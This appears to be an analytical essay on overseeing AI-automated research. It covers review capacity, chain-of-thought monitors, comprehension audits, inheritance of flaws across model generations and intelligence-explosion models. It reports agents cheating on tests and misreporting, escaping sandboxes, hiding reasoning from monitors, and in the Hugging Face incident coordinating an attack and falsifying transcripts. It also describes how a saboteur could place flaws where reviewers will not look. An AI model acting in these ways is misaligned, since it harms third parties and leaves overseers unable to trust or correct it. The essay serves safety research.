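The result depends on flaws arising by accident, in predictable places. A misaligned system that knew which code people read could put its flaws in the rest, where reviewers would catch 1/6 × 60% = 10% of them. Flaws could also end up there unintentionally if an AI system sorted the code and sometimes labelled critical changes as routine. People should therefore write and check the sorting rule themselves, and at least some of the code they read outside the critical tenth should still be chosen at random.

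### Relying on summaries

Besides code, agents write plans, experiment logs and long stretches of reasoning. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) considers 10,000 AI researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. That comes to roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute get through about 100 million words a day, so the output is about 10,000 times what they can read. If the world's computing power keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it, the ratio will reach about a million by September 2030.

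Human oversight on this scale has to rely on summaries written by AI. Lermen assumes that every agent writes around the clock at close to the top speed of current hardware, but the argument would hold even at a hundredth of that rate, because the agents would still write 100 times as much as the thousand readers could read.

The compression itself may not be new. No research director reads every notebook in a large institute, and a team's work for a year may reach the director as two pages. But the people who wrote those pages understood the work, had motives of their own and had colleagues who could contradict them. If AI systems do both the research and the summarising, a director may have nobody to ask. Lermen points out that the arrangement depends on a reliable and aligned AI overseer, which alignment research has yet to produce.

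People can check some summaries against the original logs. The invented laboratory in the previous section ran 400 small experiments a week. Suppose one summary in a hundred is seriously misleading, and staff check 20 a week at random. Their chance of finding a misleading one in a given week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over 13 weeks it rises to 93%, but by then the laboratory has received about 50 misleading summaries and may have acted on most of them. Spot checks like these can find common distortions but are unlikely to catch a rare one in time. Lermen also expects people to stop checking carefully once the first few rounds of results prove accurate, as studies of other automated systems have found.

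### Whether AI reviewers do better

Human review was never very reliable, and AI may already be better at parts of it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. The company examined past incidents on claude.ai and concluded that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. All of these bugs had got past engineers whom the company ranks among the best in the world at building such systems.

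For ordinary errors, this is a good argument against insisting on human review at every step. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and could read all 480,000 lines in the example. If a laboratory turned it off and left the review to people alone, more bugs would probably get through.

Anthropic's figure can't show that Claude is the better reviewer overall, though. The sample contains only bugs that people had missed, so the human score on it has to be zero. Nobody counted the bugs that people had caught and Claude would have missed. Claude would also have missed about two-thirds of the bugs in the sample. These bugs were accidental, and catching them is a different test from catching a flaw that a capable system has tried to hide.

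The reviewer's motive matters for hidden flaws. If the same model writes and reviews the code, the writer and reviewer could share an unintended aim. Even without such an aim, copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws together let through 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones. A model from a different developer would probably share fewer blind spots with the writer, although similar training data could still give them some in common.

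AI review can therefore take over much of the detection, and it can block a change if the laboratory lets it. But people learn nothing from it, and it removes most of the delay that human review creates. Bodkin and colleagues hold that it can't substitute for human understanding until a developer can present a strong safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. That demand seems excessive for a misplaced button on a website, but it is much more reasonable for the code that monitors agents or for a filter that determines what a successor learns.

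### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many laboratories also use AI monitors to look for misbehaviour in an agent's actions and in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. A harmful plan may show up in that reasoning before the agent acts on it. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that monitoring the chain of thought misses some misbehaviour and that later choices in AI development could easily weaken it.

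The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since used its tests of new models to track the conditions that monitoring depends on. In December 2026, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their working, and are better at leaving chosen content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to. In a simulated test, they also got past a monitor that saw only actions more often than earlier models did. AISI has no figures on how often models would leave content out in ordinary use, and the models struggled to keep doing so over very long stretches of reasoning.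 AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

A developer can also weaken monitoring by accident. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) also acted on the model's written reasoning. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model came to use far fewer words associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by about a quarter. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from about one in nine to more than one in three.

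In a similar run where training did not use the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the difference, although a single pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. A person who judged the penalized model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

This problem can affect human-led teams too. Reviewers who can read only a quarter of the work need a way to pick which quarter, and a monitor is an obvious one. If models write down less of what matters, the monitor will flag the wrong parts, and the reviewers will have no easy way of knowing.

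### Examining the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the reviewers with "comprehension audits". An independent expert auditor picks a piece of research, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusion. The auditor studies the code, results and records, then at short notice calls in the people responsible for something like a thesis defence, lasting perhaps 90 minutes.

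The team has to explain what the work does, why they made the choices they did and how it might fail. They can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions about the work. They must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and know the findings and their analysis well. At least one person must know the answer for each important aspect. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

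The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. If the team fails, the laboratory must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release and must withdraw affected releases. To discourage bluffing, the plan protects individuals from punishment for what they didn't know.

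Auditors could examine only a small sample of the work. If a share *f* of all projects would fail, and auditors pick *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The method is therefore suited to its stated purpose of detecting a general loss of understanding, but it could easily miss one badly understood project in an otherwise careful laboratory unless auditors had a reason to look there.

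The proposed pilot would be a small commitment for a large laboratory. Two full-time auditors would conduct 22 audits in about three months, using roughly 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the work of giving them access and training. No frontier laboratory has yet run such a pilot, so it is unknown whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. Auditors may also struggle to distinguish what a team understood when it approved the work from what it learned shortly before the audit meeting.

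Passing would show that people understand their work, but they could still miss a flaw in it. The engineer in the first example might explain the filter perfectly and overlook a harmful change in another file. A laboratory can separately measure how often reviewers catch flaws by planting known ones, with a safeguard to remove them before they take effect. If it plants 40 in a month and reviewers catch ten, their estimated catch rate is 25%, and the true rate is probably between 14% and 40%. AISI tested a monitor for cheating in a similar way, using examples that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor might still miss cases, AISI treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

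### When review is informed

Informed review requires a reviewer who can explain the decision without help from the AI that proposed it. The reviewer needs enough time to check some of the underlying evidence as well as the AI's account of it, and must be able to reject a proposal without first having to prove it would cause harm. The laboratory should also measure how often its reviewers catch serious flaws. It can't infer this from a falling rate of human corrections. Anthropic reports such a fall in its staff's sessions with Claude, which could be because Claude makes fewer mistakes, because people look less closely, or both.

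Few laboratories could meet this standard for every line of code, and they don't need to, because an AI reviewer can handle most routine changes. The standard should apply to decisions that would be hard to reverse or that affect the laboratory's ability to notice later mistakes. These include what goes into training, which tests a model must pass and what agents are allowed to do.

A human-led process no longer has informed review once people approve decisions faster than they could understand them, once everything they know about a proposal comes from the system under review, or once they can't practically refuse, for example because so much later work depends on a change that nobody would withdraw it. An assessor should treat such a step as autonomous for the purposes of detection, even if people still set the directions and sign every approval, and even if getting their signature causes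 some delay.

The three managers who approve large training runs at the invented laboratory might be in this position. Suppose a new run includes 900 changes since the last one, and each manager spends an eight-hour day reviewing it. Together they have 24 hours, about a minute and a half per change, so they can't judge the changes themselves. Their approval could still be informed if engineers they trust understood the changes. The assessor could draw 17 of the 900 at random and ask for someone who can explain each one. An AI reviewer merges nearly everything at this laboratory, so there may be no such person for most of the 17.

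## Tracing how a misaligned AI researcher could affect later models

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to write 2,000 programming exercises, each with an automatic test. The laboratory will train its next model on these exercises, rewarding the model whenever its program passes the test. When an exercise is hard to test properly, the agent habitually writes a test that a fake solution can pass, which its developers have never noticed. A researcher looks at a few of the easier exercises and approves the whole set. In training, the next model earns rewards for fake solutions to the hard exercises, so it learns to produce them more often. The laboratory then has this model write the exercises for its successor.

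The inheritance argument turns this story into a chain with five links:

1. An AI system doing research has an unintended aim or habit.
2. It works on something that shapes its successor, such as training data, scoring or tests.
3. The effect gets past review.
4. The successor picks up the aim or habit in training.
5. The successor does the same kind of work on the model after it.

Researchers have plenty of evidence that current models have unintended habits, and laboratories already use these models in training and testing. There is some evidence that misbehaviour gets past review, but only indirect evidence that a successor model would inherit it. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) therefore treats this chain of events as a leading hypothesis about how people could lose control of AI.

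### Sabotage and carelessness

Unlike the agent in the example, which has no plan, a saboteur would deliberately shape the successor to share its own aim. Apollo Research's map covers this deliberate kind of transmission. Apollo assumes that the developer uses a highly capable system for AI research and that the system is prone to scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer doesn't share. Because a scheming system hides its intentions, a developer could use one without knowing it. Apollo doesn't assume that the system would carry out every step perfectly or escape detection.

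An agent can also pass flaws to later models carelessly, by doing sloppy work that affects training. It doesn't need goals for its successor or the ability to deceive anyone, so careless flaws are likelier than planted ones with today's models. A single careless flaw is probably less dangerous, though, because the agent hasn't tried to put it where people won't check.

Careless flaws don't necessarily cancel out, however. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, and cheating often does. If a thousand exercises contain random mistakes, the mistakes a model can exploit matter most, and they all push it towards exploiting mistakes. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misaligned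 behaviour.

People can also start this process. In the Google training run described earlier, a misplaced penalty led a model to take more shortcuts and mention them less. This did not require any AI system to intend that result.

Spot checks work better against carelessness than against a saboteur that can tell which work people will read. To guard against sabotage, a laboratory needs to use reviewers that don't share the worker's aims and to limit what the worker can change.

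### The odds over ten generations

A small calculation shows how much depends on review. Suppose a harmful flaw arises in 5% of model generations and review catches 90% of such flaws. The chance that a flaw arises and gets through in any one generation is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

If review catches only half, the chance per generation is 2.5%, and over ten generations it is

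1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

With no review, it would be about 40%. Nobody has measured how often such flaws arise, so these percentages are useful for comparing arrangements, not as forecasts. Cutting the rate of flaws from 5% to 1%, with review still catching half, also brings the total down to about 5%. Making models better aligned can therefore help as much as improving review.

Reviewers who miss a flaw in one model may still find it in a later one. If each generation's review has an independent 50% chance of finding any flaw still present, the chance that the tenth model carries one is only about 5%, because reviewers will have found most of the earlier flaws by then. But if they missed a flaw because nobody thought to look for that sort of behaviour, they will probably miss it next time too. In the extreme case, where reviewers always find half of all flaws and never find the other half,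 the chance that the tenth model carries one is the full 22%.

This calculation does not depend on who directs the research. A human-led team that catches half the flaws runs the same 22% risk over ten generations as an unsupervised loop whose automatic checks catch half, though the team may take longer. The inheritance argument therefore counts against autonomous research only to the extent that removing people lowers the share of flaws caught or leaves the remaining checkers likely to miss the same ones. Removing people will often do both, but a team that approves whatever its agents propose has already lost the protection that people were supposed to provide.

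### When the same model does the work and checks it

The 90% figure is an average over all flaws, and it can be misleading when the checker is a copy of the worker. Suppose a laboratory plants ordinary bugs in its code and finds that the checker catches 90% of them. Suppose also that one real flaw in five comes from an aim or blind spot that worker and checker share, and that the checker misses all of these. The share of flaws it misses is then

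(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 100%) = 28%.

The chance that at least one gets through in ten generations rises from about 5% to about 13%, although the laboratory's own test still shows a 90% catch rate.

Adding more copies hardly helps. A second checker running the same model brings the chance down to about 10%, even if the two copies miss ordinary bugs independently. A laboratory that assumed all their misses were unrelated would multiply the two miss rates and get about 0.5%, underestimating its risk by a factor of 20.

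The problem can also get worse over time, because the laboratory will probably use a successor that inherits a blind spot as its next checker. The model best placed to pass on the flaw would then also be responsible for finding it. At the invented laboratory, AI writes and grades the tests and reviews nearly every change. If one model does all of this, the main independent check on a shared flaw is the managers' hurried approval of large training runs. Grading the tests with another developer's model would be an easy improvement, provided that model doesn't have the same flaw.

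### What current models do when tempted

Most evidence about unintended habits comes from tests that give a model a chance to cheat or exceed its permissions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and the researchers blamed training techniques. The models also didn't acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. A laboratory therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it did the work honestly.

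Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat, with results for 20 models. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had the job of freeing space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. These are some of the rates from Gray Swan and InternetUA:

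| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences between the lowest rates mean little, because 25 scenarios repeated five times make at least 125 runs, and 0.8% of 125 is one run. The gap between 1% and 50% is far too large to be chance, and it suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating. An assessor should ask for the rate of the specific model doing the work. A laboratory might well use a cheaper model to write training data in bulk, and that model's cheating rate could then matter more than the flagship's.

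AI agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic also tests whether its models will leave one. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help them finish. The test has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside.

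The test distinguishes reaching outside from using what is there without reasonable authorisation. Claude Mythos 5 used what was there without such authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, which were released later, did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. These newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so most of the improvement was in how they acted after reaching outside.

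Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. A saboteur would have little reason to stop because of a clearer instruction, so this suggests that much of the behaviour was closer to carelessness than sabotage. It also means that a laboratory can prevent much of it with little effort.

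Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models did better. They might have recognised the test, and that possibility deserves some weight. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites evidence from a separate set of audits, in which Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour.

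Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same level of awareness of being tested, yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources at least eight times as often. Recognising tests is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the audits and the sandbox scenarios differ too much for this comparison to settle the question.

None of these rates measures how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour. Agents also misbehave when nobody is trying to provoke them. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access on and its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists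 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its scope and engaged in some form of deception. The list can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many other incidents went unnoticed or how many tasks went well.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case of many agents misbehaving together. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

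OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible exercises. They found one another on a message board that OpenAI had never approved, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the exercises.

The agents then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. They believed an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents' existing answers would have passed. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

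In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They took part because it might help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

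Agents that can communicate may fail together, which matters for any plan to have them check each other. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% soon joined in. That figure is too high an estimate for agents in general, because these agents had already stayed on a board largely devoted to cheating, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in all. It still shows that agents can fail together, and a calculation that treats them as independent checkers would then be badly wrong.

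The agents also interfered with the evidence. At least 20% of those METR studied expressed interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had successfully falsified. All the falsified entries METR noticed were small trials, but more extensive ones would have been harder to spot. In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they meant to fool the scorer, never people, but the false entries would also have misled a reviewer who trusted the transcripts.

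The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can have an unintended habit, persist in it and hide some of what they do. It is much weaker evidence about whether later models would inherit such a habit, because these agents were taking a test and had no part in building a later model. They might have affected later models if they had tampered with the models and datasets that Hugging Face hosts, since other developers build on them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports finding no evidence that the agents altered any public models or datasets.

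### Whether a successor has inherited a flaw this way

None of these tests and incidents is a documented case of a harmful trait passing to a successor through AI-run research, but some resemble parts of that process. The two OpenAI coding agents mentioned earlier weakened safeguards meant to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI also said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, two months before the attack. If training rewarded any agents that used such a board to cheat, it could have strengthened that behaviour, but METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

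To show that a bad habit was passed from one model to the next, investigators would have to show that the earlier model's work on the later one caused the habit there. Finding the habit in both models would not be enough, because both might have learned it from the same internet text or from a scoring mistake that people made twice. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such investigations need access that includes the ability to run the models, search the training data and remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. To test for inheritance this way, investigators would train one copy of the later model with the earlier model's contributions and one without them, then compare the two. Using a small model would make the test affordable, though the result might not hold for a large one.

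The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, so very few models have come from research led mostly by AI. Most of the evidence that could reveal inheritance is also inside the laboratories. Still, the lack of a case counts against treating the chain as an established process, and a laboratory that already uses AI-written training data could start looking for a case now.

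### Whether AI researchers may be safer than feared

Perhaps AI systems will be aligned well enough that the chain rarely starts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is very unlikely in the models it covers. It relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, details of how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each of these alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

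Combining these lines of evidence supports the stronger conclusion only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the alignment assessment and the reassuring experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. It also thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if the misalignment existed, so its case depends more on the models being aligned than on catching one that isn't.

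The monitoring evidence is mixed too. Anthropic says that monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no long-running strategic deception. It also says the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Overall, the evidence is a fairly good reason to doubt that today's models are secretly shaping their successors, but it does little to rule out careless transmission, which the ordinary cheating that Gray Swan measures could be enough to cause.

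AI systems that do research also leave much fuller records than people do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into outside systems. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. No company could search its employees' conduct in this way. If a later model had a bad habit, similar records might show which agent had written which parts of its training data.

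The same search shows why records can't replace a check before training. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. In seven months, a laboratory could train a successor and use it to help build the next model, leaving two models to repair. Claude was also searching for Claude's misbehaviour, so a shared blind spot could have affected the result. METR faced a similar problem with the Hugging Face transcripts, which were so long that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

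The most hopeful reply is that AI will speed up safety research too. In an early sign of this, Claude agents far outperformed two people on a safety problem in the April project described earlier. Anthropic thinks later models may be aligned and capable enough to find solutions people haven't found, or wise enough to stop development if they can't. It also says that one of the things it is least certain about is how alignment gets solved in a world of self-improving AI.

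Better safety research could offset the risk, but only if it improves review faster than the laboratory adds new generations of models. If it raises the share of flaws caught from 50% to 90%, the chance of at least one flaw getting through in ten generations falls from 22% to 5%. If faster research also means that the laboratory trains 20 generations in the same period, the chance rises to about 10%. With 100 generations it is about 39%, and reducing it to 5% would require catching 99% of flaws. The agents' capabilities work could therefore cancel out much of the benefit of their safety work, depending on how the laboratory divides their time.

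AI agents that do safety research can also affect later models. A misaligned agent could falsify results, and a careless one could produce a method that only appears to work. The winning method in the April project didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, though nobody has suggested sabotage. Agents can contribute most safely where people can check a result without trusting the agents' account of it. For example, people can test a tool for finding hidden flaws on flaws they planted themselves.

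## Calculating whether progress could speed up without people

The argument that AI progress could run away depends on how much people slow research down. While people do part of the work at their own pace, AI help can speed up research only up to a limit. If AI does all the work, each improvement also enlarges the workforce that makes the next one, so progress could keep speeding up. Whether this would happen depends on a few numbers that researchers have measured poorly.

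### The ceiling that people set

Under Amdahl's law, a team that keeps a tenth of its work at human pace can go at most ten times faster. In general, if *h* is the share of the work that stays at human pace and *S* is how many times faster the rest becomes, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*S*).

However large *S* gets, the result can't exceed 1/*h*.

| Share at human pace | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
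|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| None | 10 | 100 | None |

Each halving of the human share of the work doubles the ceiling on overall speed, so the last few per cent matter most. But a higher ceiling helps a laboratory little if its AI is too slow to reach it. If AI does its part ten times faster, removing the last 1% of human work raises the overall speed only from 9.2 to 10 times the original speed.

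Sceptics of large speed-ups often rely on this law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) calculates that if AI did 40% of scientific work 90 times faster, the work as a whole would go only about 65% faster. The law is also a reason not to read Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code as an eightfold rise in research. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from the rise in code that coding agents have plausibly made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

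Amdahl's law, though, assumes that nothing AI does can make up for scarce human work. A team short of human judgement could, for example, use AI to run 50 experiments for each decision instead of five, and so decide on better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

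Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a number σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The ceiling on research, as a multiple of what the same people could do alone, becomes

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where ^ means "to the power of". At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's ceiling. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model of automation, a 10% human share allows research to run up to about 370 times faster. Getting near that would take almost unlimited AI labour, so it isn't a forecast. But it means that nobody should treat "at most ten times" as a guarantee that comes with keeping 10% of the work in human hands.

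### A model of research without people

With no human share, Amdahl's law sets no ceiling, and working out the pace takes a different model. Chan, Winter and colleagues use one that economists developed to describe innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, which rises when better algorithms, data and code get more out of the same chips. dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. At β = 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

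Under full automation, the researchers are software too. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k^λ × A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next, so progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, that rate falls over time.

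For their worked case, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages from historical studies of three fields of AI research, which gives an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

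4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software would be about 500 times better. If r were 1, the same nine doublings would take about 40 months. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, r would be 0.8 and the doublings would take more than six years, with the ninth alone taking over a year.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the timing depends on the gap between λ and β. If λ and β were both half as large as in the worked case, r would still be 1.39, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

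The worked case also starts from today's pace, although full automation would suddenly add a lot of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI systems working for up to eight hours on a set of research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens each, so that capacity corresponds to roughly 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that none of the capacity would be used to serve customers.

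The growth equation is a poor guide to what such a jump would do. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million is a 10,000-fold rise, and at λ = 1.40 it would instantly make progress about 400,000 times faster (10,000^1.4), which nobody predicts. Economists have checked equations of this kind against economies growing by a few per cent a year, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and there is little reason to trust them so far outside that range. The 17-month figure is best read as showing what r = 1.39 would mean if nothing else limited progress.

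### How far to trust the estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made an early case that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli compares its range with other estimates, which include these:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields, from Forethought | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
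| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models, from Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Chan and colleagues average three figures, including the language-model and vision figures. The third has a range of 0.38 to 2.71, so two of the three ranges extend below 1, the point at which progress would fade.

The language-model estimate is the most relevant, and its whole range lies above 1. But it comes from a period when compute was growing very fast, and some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with plenty of computing power but fairly small ones without it. If growing compute made past software progress possible, r would be lower in a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

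Other errors could mean that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's main training run, such as better tools for agents. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could match an exceptional one. The studies behind the 17-month case measure labour by counting paper authors, which could bias the result either way.

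I think these numbers make acceleration after full automation somewhat more likely than not, if other bottlenecks don't prevent it. They are too rough to predict when it would happen. r must eventually fall below 1, because software will approach physical limits. An explosion would require r to stay above 1 for long enough, and nine doublings would already be a great deal of progress.

### Chips for experiments

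The growth model leaves out compute. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 large experiments a month, and ten of those its researchers choose lead to an improvement. A million AI researchers might choose much better, but even if every experiment succeeded, the laboratory would make only ten times as many improvements as before. To progress faster than that, it would need experiments that use less compute or larger gains from each one.

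Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can make up for scarce compute. They used changes in the mix of chips and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages, to estimate another elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

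They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but about zero when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run. An elasticity of zero means that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because computing got cheaper over the period, while the cost of one of these large experiments rose faster than wages.

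The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could badly distort the second result if the true ratio changed.

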